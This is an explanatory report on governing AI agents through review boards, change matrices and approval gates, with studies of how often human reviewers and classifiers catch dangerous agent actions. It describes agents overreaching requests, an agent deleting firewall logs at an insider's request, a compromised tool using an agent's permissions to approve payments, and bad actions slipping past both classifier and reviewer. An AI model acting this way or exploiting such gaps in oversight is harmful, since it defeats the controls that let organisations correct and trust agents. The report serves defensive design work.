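| Less senior engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes | Financial Times | False; Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
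| Changes to about 335 systems need two reviews for 90 days | Business Insider | The statement doesn't mention it |

The last two rows can both be right. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews applies whether or not the engineer used AI, so it isn't specific to engineers working with AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of a senior sign-off rule. Without the internal documents, nobody outside Amazon can be sure how far the two accounts conflict.

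Amazon says the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user error spread too widely. But it also says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In Amazon's account, the tool didn't act on production, so a gate that checks only agents' actions would have missed the change. Ordinary change control has to cover people who carry out an agent's suggestions by hand.

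Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the outages as a warning about deploying AI in production, but they are at least as much a warning about bypassing change control. If OpenClawAI's account of 5 March is correct, a second reviewer would have helped only if the system had blocked deployment without one. A board could have approved the policy without affecting an operator who didn't need to follow it.

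The reported reset avoids some of the problems described in the 2019 survey because it relies on reviewers rather than a central board and has an end date. It still takes reviewers' time, and Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Techzine reports that some engineers told the Financial Times they were dealing with more urgent incidents because of the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption.

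When such a reset ends, someone has to decide whether to keep the second review. The number of outages alone is a poor guide, because four serious incidents in a week is presumably unusual and the rate would probably have fallen without any new rule. It would be more informative to record how many changes the second reviewer stopped after the first had approved them, and how many of those would have caused harm.

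## What to send to the architecture review board

In the invented shop, the request to drop `old_voucher_code` reached the gate only because nobody had decided beforehand whether an agent should be able to make such requests. The architecture review board should make that decision before a team deploys an agent. It should also decide which tools and credentials the agent gets, which systems it can reach and how staff can stop it. IMDA also suggests limiting an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage.

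AWS's *Build and operate an effective architecture review board* places the main review after the design phase, before anyone builds or buys the system. An optional second review, just before deployment, checks that the finished system matches the design. For an agent, the second review shouldn't be optional, because the design may specify read-only access while an engineer has since widened the agent's role to get a demonstration working.

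### Questions for the review

The board can take these questions in order and send the design back as soon as it gets a bad answer:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the task need an agent? | A comparison with an ordinary script, or with dropping the task |
| 2. Which tools can the agent call? | A complete list, with versions and the operations each tool allows |
| 3. Whose authority does it use? | The live role's permissions, exported from the access system, and the lifetime of each credential |
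| 4. What can it reach, directly or through other agents? | A connection test from the agent's own environment, and a map of everything that reads its output |
| 5. Can it execute what it proposes? | A direct attempt with the agent's credential, which should fail |
| 6. Can someone else reconstruct what it did? | A test run that a person outside the team traces from the logs alone |
| 7. Can staff undo each kind of action? | Restore tests, with times and owners |
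| 8. Who can stop it, and how fast? | A timed drill that also cancels approved requests still waiting to run |

Teams often skip the first question, which is whether the work needs an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends considering other solutions for repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value processes. In the invented shop, a scheduled script could list every column that no query has read for 400 days. An agent would be better at using old code and tickets to work out what a strange column was for, but it would only need read access for that.

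On the third question, AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes between an agent acting for a user, within that user's permissions, and one acting autonomously, for example on a schedule. An agent that does both should have a separate credential for each. Otherwise a user might get the agent to do something the user isn't permitted to do, which security engineers call a confused deputy problem. In a scenario from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

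Logging takes longer to set up than it seems. Guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal behaviour from the highest-risk agents before tuning the rules that detect abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security notes that those agents are running during that month. The board could give a new agent read-only access for the first 30 days, but this wouldn't show what its normal changes look like, so its first weeks of making changes would also need closer attention.

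Most of the evidence in the table comes from tests on the running system, because a design document can be well written and wrong. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) studied architecture documents at a large industrial company where an AI agent wrote the first drafts. When the agent regenerated 13 documents that people had written, scores for completeness, consistency and similar qualities rose by a median of 19 percentage points. The scores didn't measure whether the designs were sound, and they warrant some caution because Klatt also built the tool at the company. Of 13 practitioners interviewed, 11 rejected agent output that no human had reviewed, and one warned that polished documents might lead reviewers to skip the review. Documents drafted this way will probably have fewer obvious gaps, but a board shouldn't take that as a sign that the agent is safe.

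### Approve, limit, make an exception or refuse

If every answer is satisfactory, the board can approve the design as it stands. More often, it will approve the design with limits, such as a shorter list of tools or a cap on daily actions. These limits become part of the approved design and apply for as long as the agent is in use.

An exception allows an agent to run even though it fails one of the organisation's requirements. Suppose a shop has a customer support agent whose account can still write to the agent's own log store, and the team needs six weeks to move the logs. The board might grant an exception until 1 December that lets the agent answer questions but not issue refunds. AWS recommends that both IT and business leaders sign off on an exception, and that every exception have an expiry date.

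The Open Group's guide, *Architecture Governance*, explains why an exception's expiry date is important. When a project breaks the agreed architecture, an organisation can enforce the architecture, grant temporary relief or change the architecture. The guide describes permanent relief as the worst option, because the organisation has changed its architecture without analysing or approving the change. Somebody therefore has to check each exception when it expires. For an agent, software can do part of this by withdrawing the extra permission on the expiry date unless the board has renewed it.

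When the board refuses a submission, it should state what would change its mind. A reason such as "the agent can approve its own requests" gives the team a specific problem to fix, unlike "too risky."

### The shop rules out column drops

The invented shop deployed `db-cleanup` without a design review. Its architecture review board reviews the agent on 20 October 2026, two weeks after the request to drop `old_voucher_code`.

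The gate worked, which is the best argument for leaving column drops in the approve class. The rollback check rejected the plain drop before it could do any harm, and a rename replaced it. But the shop drops only about one column a month, so having the agent do it saves very little work. To save that work, the shop would have to maintain an executor that can destroy data in its most important table, and the database owner would have to get every decision right.

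The board decides that no agent may drop a production column. `db-cleanup` may still look for unused columns, collect the evidence and request renames, which the owner can reverse in seconds. If renaming a column causes no trouble, a database engineer requests and runs the drop under the shop's ordinary change process. The owner still approves the drop, but no longer receives drop requests from agents.

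Under this arrangement, a person's change could still cause a bad drop, because the engineer could rely on the agent's incomplete search just as the owner might have. But the engineer is less likely to make 20 such requests in an afternoon, and no attacker can trigger a drop by planting text in something the agent reads.

To stop `db-cleanup` from emptying a column row by row instead, the board also gives it no permission to change rows in `orders`.

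*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would support an even stricter decision. The board might let `db-cleanup` work only on a copy of the database's structure and produce a list for engineers. That would be a sensible starting point for a shop with no tested gate, but the invented shop has one, so it still lets `db-cleanup` do the renames.

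### Turning the board's conditions into rules

Each condition needs something outside the agent to enforce it. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls this the most important architectural principle for securing agents. The invented board's decision becomes:

| Condition in the minutes | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The agent may read the structure of tables but no customer data | A database role with no access to rows |
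| The agent may request renames but not drops | The `change_schema` tool no longer offers a drop, and rule DB-7 returns `forbid` instead of `hold` |
| Agents may make at most five renames a week | A counter in the gate, shared by all agents |
| Permission for renames ends on 31 January 2027 unless the board renews it | A date condition in the rename rule |
| The agent must take care with finance data | Nothing, as written |

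The policy's maintainer kept DB-7, with a comment that cites the board's decision, even though the default would block drops anyway. If DB-7 were deleted, a later maintainer might mistake the gap for an oversight and add the rule again.

The last condition needs rewriting before software can apply it. If the data catalogue lists a column as belonging to finance, the shop could hold every rename of that column until the finance team replies. If nobody can turn a condition into a rule or a named person's duty, the board shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

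Database permissions can be too coarse for the limits the board wants. In PostgreSQL, an account normally has to own a table to rename one of its columns, and ownership also lets it drop columns. The shop can write a database function that only renames a column, then give the executor permission to call the function without giving it ownership of the table. A tester then uses the executor's credential to try to drop a column on a copy of the database, and confirms that the attempt fails.

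Teams can describe a policy in ordinary language, have AWS's AgentCore translate it into Cedar, and then review the result. A board member who can't read Cedar can still review the policy by listing a few requests that should pass and a few that should fail, then checking what happens to each.

### What triggers a new review

The board's approval applies to the agent as reviewed, so a new tool, wider permissions, a different model, a new data source or a move to a more critical system can each make the approval out of date. AWS warns that model updates, revised prompts, new tools and new data sources can introduce new failure modes. Design boards already use similar triggers for reviewing other systems. The University of St Andrews' *Governance process*, for example, lists changes to data storage, access and security, and changes that affect legal or regulatory compliance.

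Sending all of these changes to a full meeting would soon overwhelm the board. If the invented shop ran 12 agents and changed each one's model every quarter, a board that met monthly would have four model changes to review at every meeting, besides its other business.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* classifies each change in a matrix of technical scope and business impact, which determines the approvals, documentation and testing the change needs. AWS leaves organisations to fill in the matrix. The invented shop uses the matrix below, where "member" means that one board member reviews the change in writing. Every change must also pass its tests.

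| Technical scope | No business impact | Minor adjustment | Significant process change | Affects compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Test only | Test only | Member | Board |
| Tool | Member | Member | Board | Board |
| Model | Test only | Member | Board | Board |
| Architecture | Member | Board | Board | Board |

The shop counts wider permissions and new data sources as tool changes, and a move to a more critical system as an architecture change. AWS's four technical categories don't list these three changes separately.

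The second dimension catches changes that look trivial to an engineer. Correcting a spelling mistake in `db-cleanup`'s prompt needs only a test. Changing "unused for 400 days" to "unused for 30 days" is also a small edit, but the agent would start proposing columns for removal that quarterly reports depend on. This changes the process significantly, so a board member must review it.

The team can't tell that a new model has no business impact without testing it, so they should first run it on recorded tasks and compare its requests with the old model's. If the new model makes twice as many rename requests, the change moves at least one column to the right. Someone outside the team should confirm the classification, because the team has an incentive to choose the quickest route.

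FedRAMP, the US cloud programme, uses an ordered test instead of a matrix. Under its *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider first asks whether a change is significant, then whether it changes the service's certification class, which requires a new assessment. If the class stays the same, the provider asks whether the change is routine and then whether it is transformative. Any other change is "adaptive", the second-lowest of the four levels. An ordered test is easy to apply consistently, but an organisation that copies this one for agents should send those remaining changes to the board, because an unfamiliar change should not get light review.

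Changes that reduce an agent's powers should never wait for review. An engineer who finds that an agent has a dangerous tool should be able to remove it immediately and tell the board afterwards. AWS warns that teams bypass very heavy processes when a change is urgent, which leaves the organisation with an informal process that nobody can trace.

Some triggers produce no change request. AWS describes teams that widen an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error, without asking whether it should have had access, and never revoke the added permissions. Annual permission reviews can leave this undetected for months, so AWS recommends alerts when permissions change and more frequent reviews for high-risk agents.

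The business can also change while the agent stays the same. If the invented finance team started using the `orders` table for a tax return, a rename that was harmless in October could delay a legal filing in January. AWS suggests recording which business processes each agent serves, notifying the agent's owner when a process changes, and checking periodically, for example every quarter, that the agent still fits.

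### Should organisations keep these boards?

Gurevich and Kaur (2026), in *Stop Policing Projects, Start Steering Strategy (by Killing the ARB)*, argue that architecture review boards hinder innovation now that agents can deliver software almost instantly. They want heads of enterprise architecture to turn these boards into architecture strategy boards, which would sort work by risk and collaborate with partners across the organisation. Despite the paper's title, the proposal in the abstract would keep some reviews. Gurevich and Kaur are analysts at the research firm Gartner, which has made only the abstract public, so readers without a subscription can't tell whether the claim rests on a survey, client interviews or the analysts' opinion.

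AWS's *Empower your teams with modern architecture governance* argues that a sign-off early in a project soon goes out of date, and can give false assurance if nobody checks the system afterwards. AWS proposes pre-approved designs, written records of each decision, approval without meetings, and continuous automated checks, with formal sign-off kept for unusual cases. It cites the carmaker BMW as a successful example of moving from sign-offs to shared patterns, and reports that Japan's Digital Agency uses an AI assistant to speed up migration reviews for hundreds of systems. AWS gives no figures for failures or delays before and after these changes, and it sells many of the tools it recommends.

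AWS's guide to running a board argues the opposite with equally little data. It claims that a good board reduces costs, security events and later rework, but doesn't measure any of them. Like the other post, though, it recommends automating reviews, and it reserves live meetings for the most complex and important designs.

The strongest reason to keep an architecture review board is that some risks can't be seen by looking at any single action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* argues that security risks often come from interactions between components. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an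 alert. An approver who saw one of those payments might find nothing wrong with it, but a reviewer with a map of the whole system could ask why a low-risk tool has any route to payments.

The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows how such a failure could happen, but not how often it does or how often a board would prevent it. It also counts against one-off reviews, because the company checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Automated checks can watch for permission changes every day, but someone first has to realise that a combination of permissions is dangerous and write a rule for it.

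FedRAMP has replaced permission with notice. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that cloud providers no longer have to ask the government before improving their own services. FedRAMP describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services. That is good evidence that asking permission burdened providers, but not that security is as good without it. FedRAMP can still bring back advance approval as part of a formal corrective action plan, according to its *Significant Change Notifications*.

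The DORA research programme's 2019 survey doesn't settle the matter either, because it asked about approval of production changes, not reviews of designs.

On this evidence, an organisation should keep a board to review new powers and new combinations of powers, and let pre-approved designs cover the rest. The invented shop's board could approve a design for reporting agents, with a read-only role, a fixed list of tools and no way to send data outside the company. Any team could then deploy such an agent without a meeting. But, as AWS acknowledges, when the board changes the design, someone has to update every agent already built from it. An organisation without automated checks should build them before it gives up its sign-offs, which may be its only control until then.

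### Learning from refusals and incidents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends prioritizing reviews of high-risk incidents, including cases where a person denied an agent's action. The change advisory board uses these denials to improve the approval process, while the architecture review board examines why the agent was able to make the request.

If the database owner keeps refusing the same kind of action, the board can remove the agent's ability to take it. If the policy keeps blocking a tool that no rule covers, the agent may need the tool for its work or may be trying to get around an earlier refusal, and the board needs the agent's logs to tell which. When an action is refused because its evidence is out of date, the cause is usually slow approval, which needs no change to the agent's design.

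In the invented shop, the first incident happens a week after the review, when the rename breaks the finance report and the on-call engineer undoes the rename. The board asks for a record of when anyone last read each column. It gives this record to the gate rather than the agent, because the gate has to produce the evidence and the agent doesn't need another data source. It also extends the minimum trial after a rename from 100 days to 400 to cover annual reports.

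The same records can support giving an agent more freedom. AWS advises recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results stay good, people can move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, one type of operation at a time. Bad results should reverse that change. AWS also expects some limits to stay in place however well an agent performs, because the possible damage is unacceptable. The invented board treats its ban on column drops as one of these limits, so a year of successful renames wouldn't lift it.

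The board should also examine its own record. AWS recommends tracking how long approvals take and changing a process that is too slow or catches too few problems. If the hypothetical board reviews 20 reporting agents and changes nothing in any of them, it should stop reviewing them individually. If incidents keep involving powers that it approved without comment, it needs to change the questions it asks or the evidence it uses.

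## How often reviewers catch a bad action

Even if a gate holds every restricted action and shows the approver accurate evidence, a bad action will still get through if the approver approves it. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often reviewers approve bad actions, but none tested named approvers deciding on real production changes.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

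Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, software that screens each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

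Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start.

### How far the result applies to named approvers

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results as it made auto mode the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in the classifier doing well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier.

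Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in deploying and running software and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier didn't monitor file edits. Ambiguous tasks are harder than most real ones, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

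Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The 13.6% figure is a good warning about quick prompts but a poor estimate of how often the database owner in the invented shop would catch a mistake. The testers were in a worse position than a named approver because they had no evidence pack, weren't responsible for the system and were in the middle of other work when the prompt appeared. The database owner opens a request in order to judge it, and would have to organise the recovery if the change went wrong. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the invented column drop looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the finance report.

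Claude Code's users seem to look more closely at larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. But a user may reject a safe plan just to change it, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions when they review plans.

### Higher catch rates in smaller experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much evidence they saw.

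| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests per reviewer | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest evidence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

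The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither 60% nor 76% is a safe estimate of the catch rate in production. Someone who finds a problem in every second request has a reason to keep looking. Bad requests are usually much rarer in production, and an approver may go for weeks without seeing one.

The rates also depend on what counts as bad. Yan counted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as a bad action, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves let it through, but many of them may have welcomed the call.

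In another of Yan's groups, a model decided which actions to send to a person for approval. It sent ten of the 18, including all seven that went too far, and the participants approved 46% of those seven. So even when a model sends every bad action to a person, reviewers can still approve about half of them.

### Why reviewers say yes

Fatigue is one reason reviewers miss bad actions, and poor prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a fresh, careful reviewer would struggle to judge it.

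Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A gate that requires a written reason only for refusals likewise makes refusing a bad action take more effort than approving it.

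Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the number of defects they found varied a lot. The invented database owner could likewise reread the code search, rerun the tests and feel sure about dropping the column, even though neither check covers a finance spreadsheet.

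*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 professional developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action without close review. Still, training that only describes past incidents is unlikely to be enough.

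Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on the use of algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the vast majority of research found people unable to do what these policies expected of them, and that the policies therefore gave a false sense of security.

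In one of Green's examples, police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In another, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice but usually made the decision worse. Child welfare staff in one US county did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors. These cases involve predictions about people, which are harder to check than a database command. But Green's remedy, that an organisation should have evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, also applies to approval gates.

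### A person behind a classifier

It seems natural to use both a classifier and a person, so that each catches what the other misses. If their errors were independent, knowing that the classifier had missed a command would reveal nothing about whether the person would miss it too. The share of dangerous commands that passed both would then be the two miss rates multiplied together:

0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

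Anthropic's figures allow a check of this assumption. The classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked six, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester to the classifier raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 commands (10.4%) passed both checks. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

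The most likely explanation is that the testers and the classifier judged the same text, so a command that looked safe to one often looked safe to the other. The overlap could be worse in production, because an approver who knows that a classifier has already passed a request may check it less carefully, whereas the testers and the classifier judged the commands separately. An attacker can also word a request to get past both the classifier and the approver.

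As with two human approvers, the second check adds most when it uses different knowledge from the first. A person who reviews actions after a classifier should therefore know things that aren't in the command, such as which finance reports use a column.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review repays its cost when

failure probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the review

Suppose that 0.2% of the requests in some class would each cause a loss of $500,000, and that reviewers catch 14% of the bad ones, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The review is then worth

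0.002 × 0.14 × $500,000 = $140

If a 15-minute review costs $30 in staff time, it is worth doing, even though the reviewer misses six bad requests out of seven. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Value of one review |
|---|---|
| None | $140 |
| Catch rate of 5%, as late in Anthropic's sessions | $50 |
| Catch rate of 76%, as with Hossain and colleagues' fullest evidence | $760 |
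| Loss of $5,000, because a tested rollback limits the damage | $1.40 |
| A classifier goes first, and the reviewer catches only the extra 0.57% that Anthropic's testers did | $5.70 |

The fourth row is a good reason to fund rollback before reviewers. The last row shows that a review adds little if it repeats what software has already done.

The cost of a review should include delay and wrongly refused requests. When given the fullest evidence, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 14% of the harmless requests. If each wrong refusal costs $200 in lost time, that adds an average of about $28 to each review of a harmless request.

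The failure probability is usually a guess, so it should be checked against the number of failures it implies. If the invented shop's agents made 30 requests like this every working day, a 0.2% failure rate would mean 15 failures a year and $7.5 million in losses. A shop that has never had such a failure should use a much lower probability, or apply the example only to its few most dangerous actions. The formula also counts a loss that would close the business as just a large number, so the owners may sensibly pay more than the formula suggests to avoid one.

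### Supervising outcomes instead

Some critics would stop requiring approval for individual actions. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology executive at the network company Extreme Networks, argues that people should instead judge outcomes and whether the agent stayed within its limits. Reviewers would then see an action's result instead of having to predict it, and nobody would have to answer approval prompts at night. Experienced users may already work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research by Anthropic suggesting that they approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users do, but also interrupt their agents more often.

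Outcome supervision can also miss bad actions. In one of the executive's examples, an agent repairs a network fault but makes three other changes that are broader than intended, and the person who reads the logs in the morning doesn't notice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people still have to do the work of checking, but they do it by setting the agent's limits beforehand and validating the result afterwards. A short summary can hide the step that mattered, especially if the agent wrote it.

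Checking the outcome of an irreversible action comes too late to prevent it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if an agent has committed such an action before it asks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides actions much as the published classification schemes do. It recommends logging low-risk steps and checking them later, and usually requiring a preview and approval for high-impact ones. The invented shop could check the outcomes of restarts and keep requiring the database owner's approval for schema changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Given how its testers performed, that advice makes sense only if those reviews are much better than a quick look at a prompt.

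### How to measure a gate

Organisations should test human review like any other control. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, says the timing, effectiveness and failure modes of human review all need direct evaluation. Four measures are practical for an approval gate, but each can mislead.

Of the four methods, only planted test requests measure the catch rate directly. The organisation sends the approver a request it knows is bad and records the decision. Waiting for real bad requests takes too long. In an example from Jarmak, an ordinary sample of 100 items contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

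The invented shop can test its approvers by submitting a complete request that the executor will refuse to run even if someone approves it. It shouldn't copy Anthropic's method of changing only the text on the screen, because approvers need to trust that the screen shows what will run. They should know that tests happen, but not which requests are tests.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the database owner stops 15 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. With 150 tests and the same success rate, the range narrows to roughly 68% to 82%. The shop could run 150 tests in a year by planting three requests a week across all its approvers, although the result would measure the group's catch rate rather than any one person's.

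The tests should include realistic mistakes, because an approver who catches every command to delete a whole database may still miss a stale code search or an omitted dependency. They should also be requests that experts agree are bad, since a test with a disputed answer measures the approver's preferences as much as their attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about 125 agent actions. Human experts may agree more or less.

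The refusal rate, which IMDA suggests tracking, is much easier to collect but is only weak evidence of how often reviewers catch bad actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a long run of approvals doesn't prove that people are happy for the agent to act alone. The rate is more useful alongside the results of planted requests. If an approver refuses 2% of real requests but 80% of planted ones, the agent is probably making good requests.

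Decision time can show that an approver couldn't have read the evidence, such as when they take four seconds over a ten-line pack, but it shows little else. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 39 seconds with a chronological log and 33 seconds with the same facts arranged around the consequence, yet they approved more unsafe requests with the log. A long decision time can also include time the approver spent away from the review.

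Counting later reversals, which are approved changes that someone undid, draws on real work but misses harm that nobody has noticed and mistakes that nobody can undo. It also treats some good decisions as failures. In the invented shop, the on-call engineer reversed the column rename after the finance report broke, but the owner had approved it partly to find out whether anything still used the column. Someone has to read each case before counting it as a mistake.

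Reversals also can't be used to judge refusals, because a refused action never runs. Each month, the organization can give a second expert a random sample of refused requests, without showing the original decision, and ask whether each action should have been allowed.

### Which remedies have evidence

Giving reviewers better evidence has the most direct experimental support as a way to catch more bad actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43% when they saw the exact inputs, and to 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered it to 24%, but the study was too small to rule out that this last improvement was due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the short description, and approvals of harmless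 requests fell from 92% to 86%.

The clearer screen didn't help when the danger depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with each layout. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs, which show what a change would alter, reported reviewing several risky types of action more closely. That fits the experiment, although careful people may be more likely to look at diffs.

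A new interface can also make oversight worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks contributed. An organisation that redesigns its approval screen should therefore compare catch rates before and after, not just ask approvers whether they prefer the new one.

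Sending reviewers fewer requests is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. This reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions when every action was sent for review, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. The simulation therefore shows how too many requests could make a gate less safe, but not how many requests real reviewers can handle.

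Yan's experiment suggests the opposite. One group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. That group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Most participants had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, then said yes when the agent asked. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel safer. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after 200.

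Removing dangerous actions before anyone has to judge them is more promising. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how often users faced a problematic action more than it affected their ability to correct one. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. With no human reviewer, the software cut successful attacks on one agent from 52 to six in 120 runs, but it also stopped a few harmless tasks. The tests used prepared scenarios with complete records of the agent's actions, and a real company may not have such records.

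There is a good argument for having approvers regularly do the kind of work they review, but less evidence that it helps. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseeing an automated system weakens the skills that oversight requires. A database owner who only approves an agent's schema changes may eventually lose the ability to spot a bad one. The example shop could have the owner write some of the changes by hand and use the planted requests to test whether this makes a difference.
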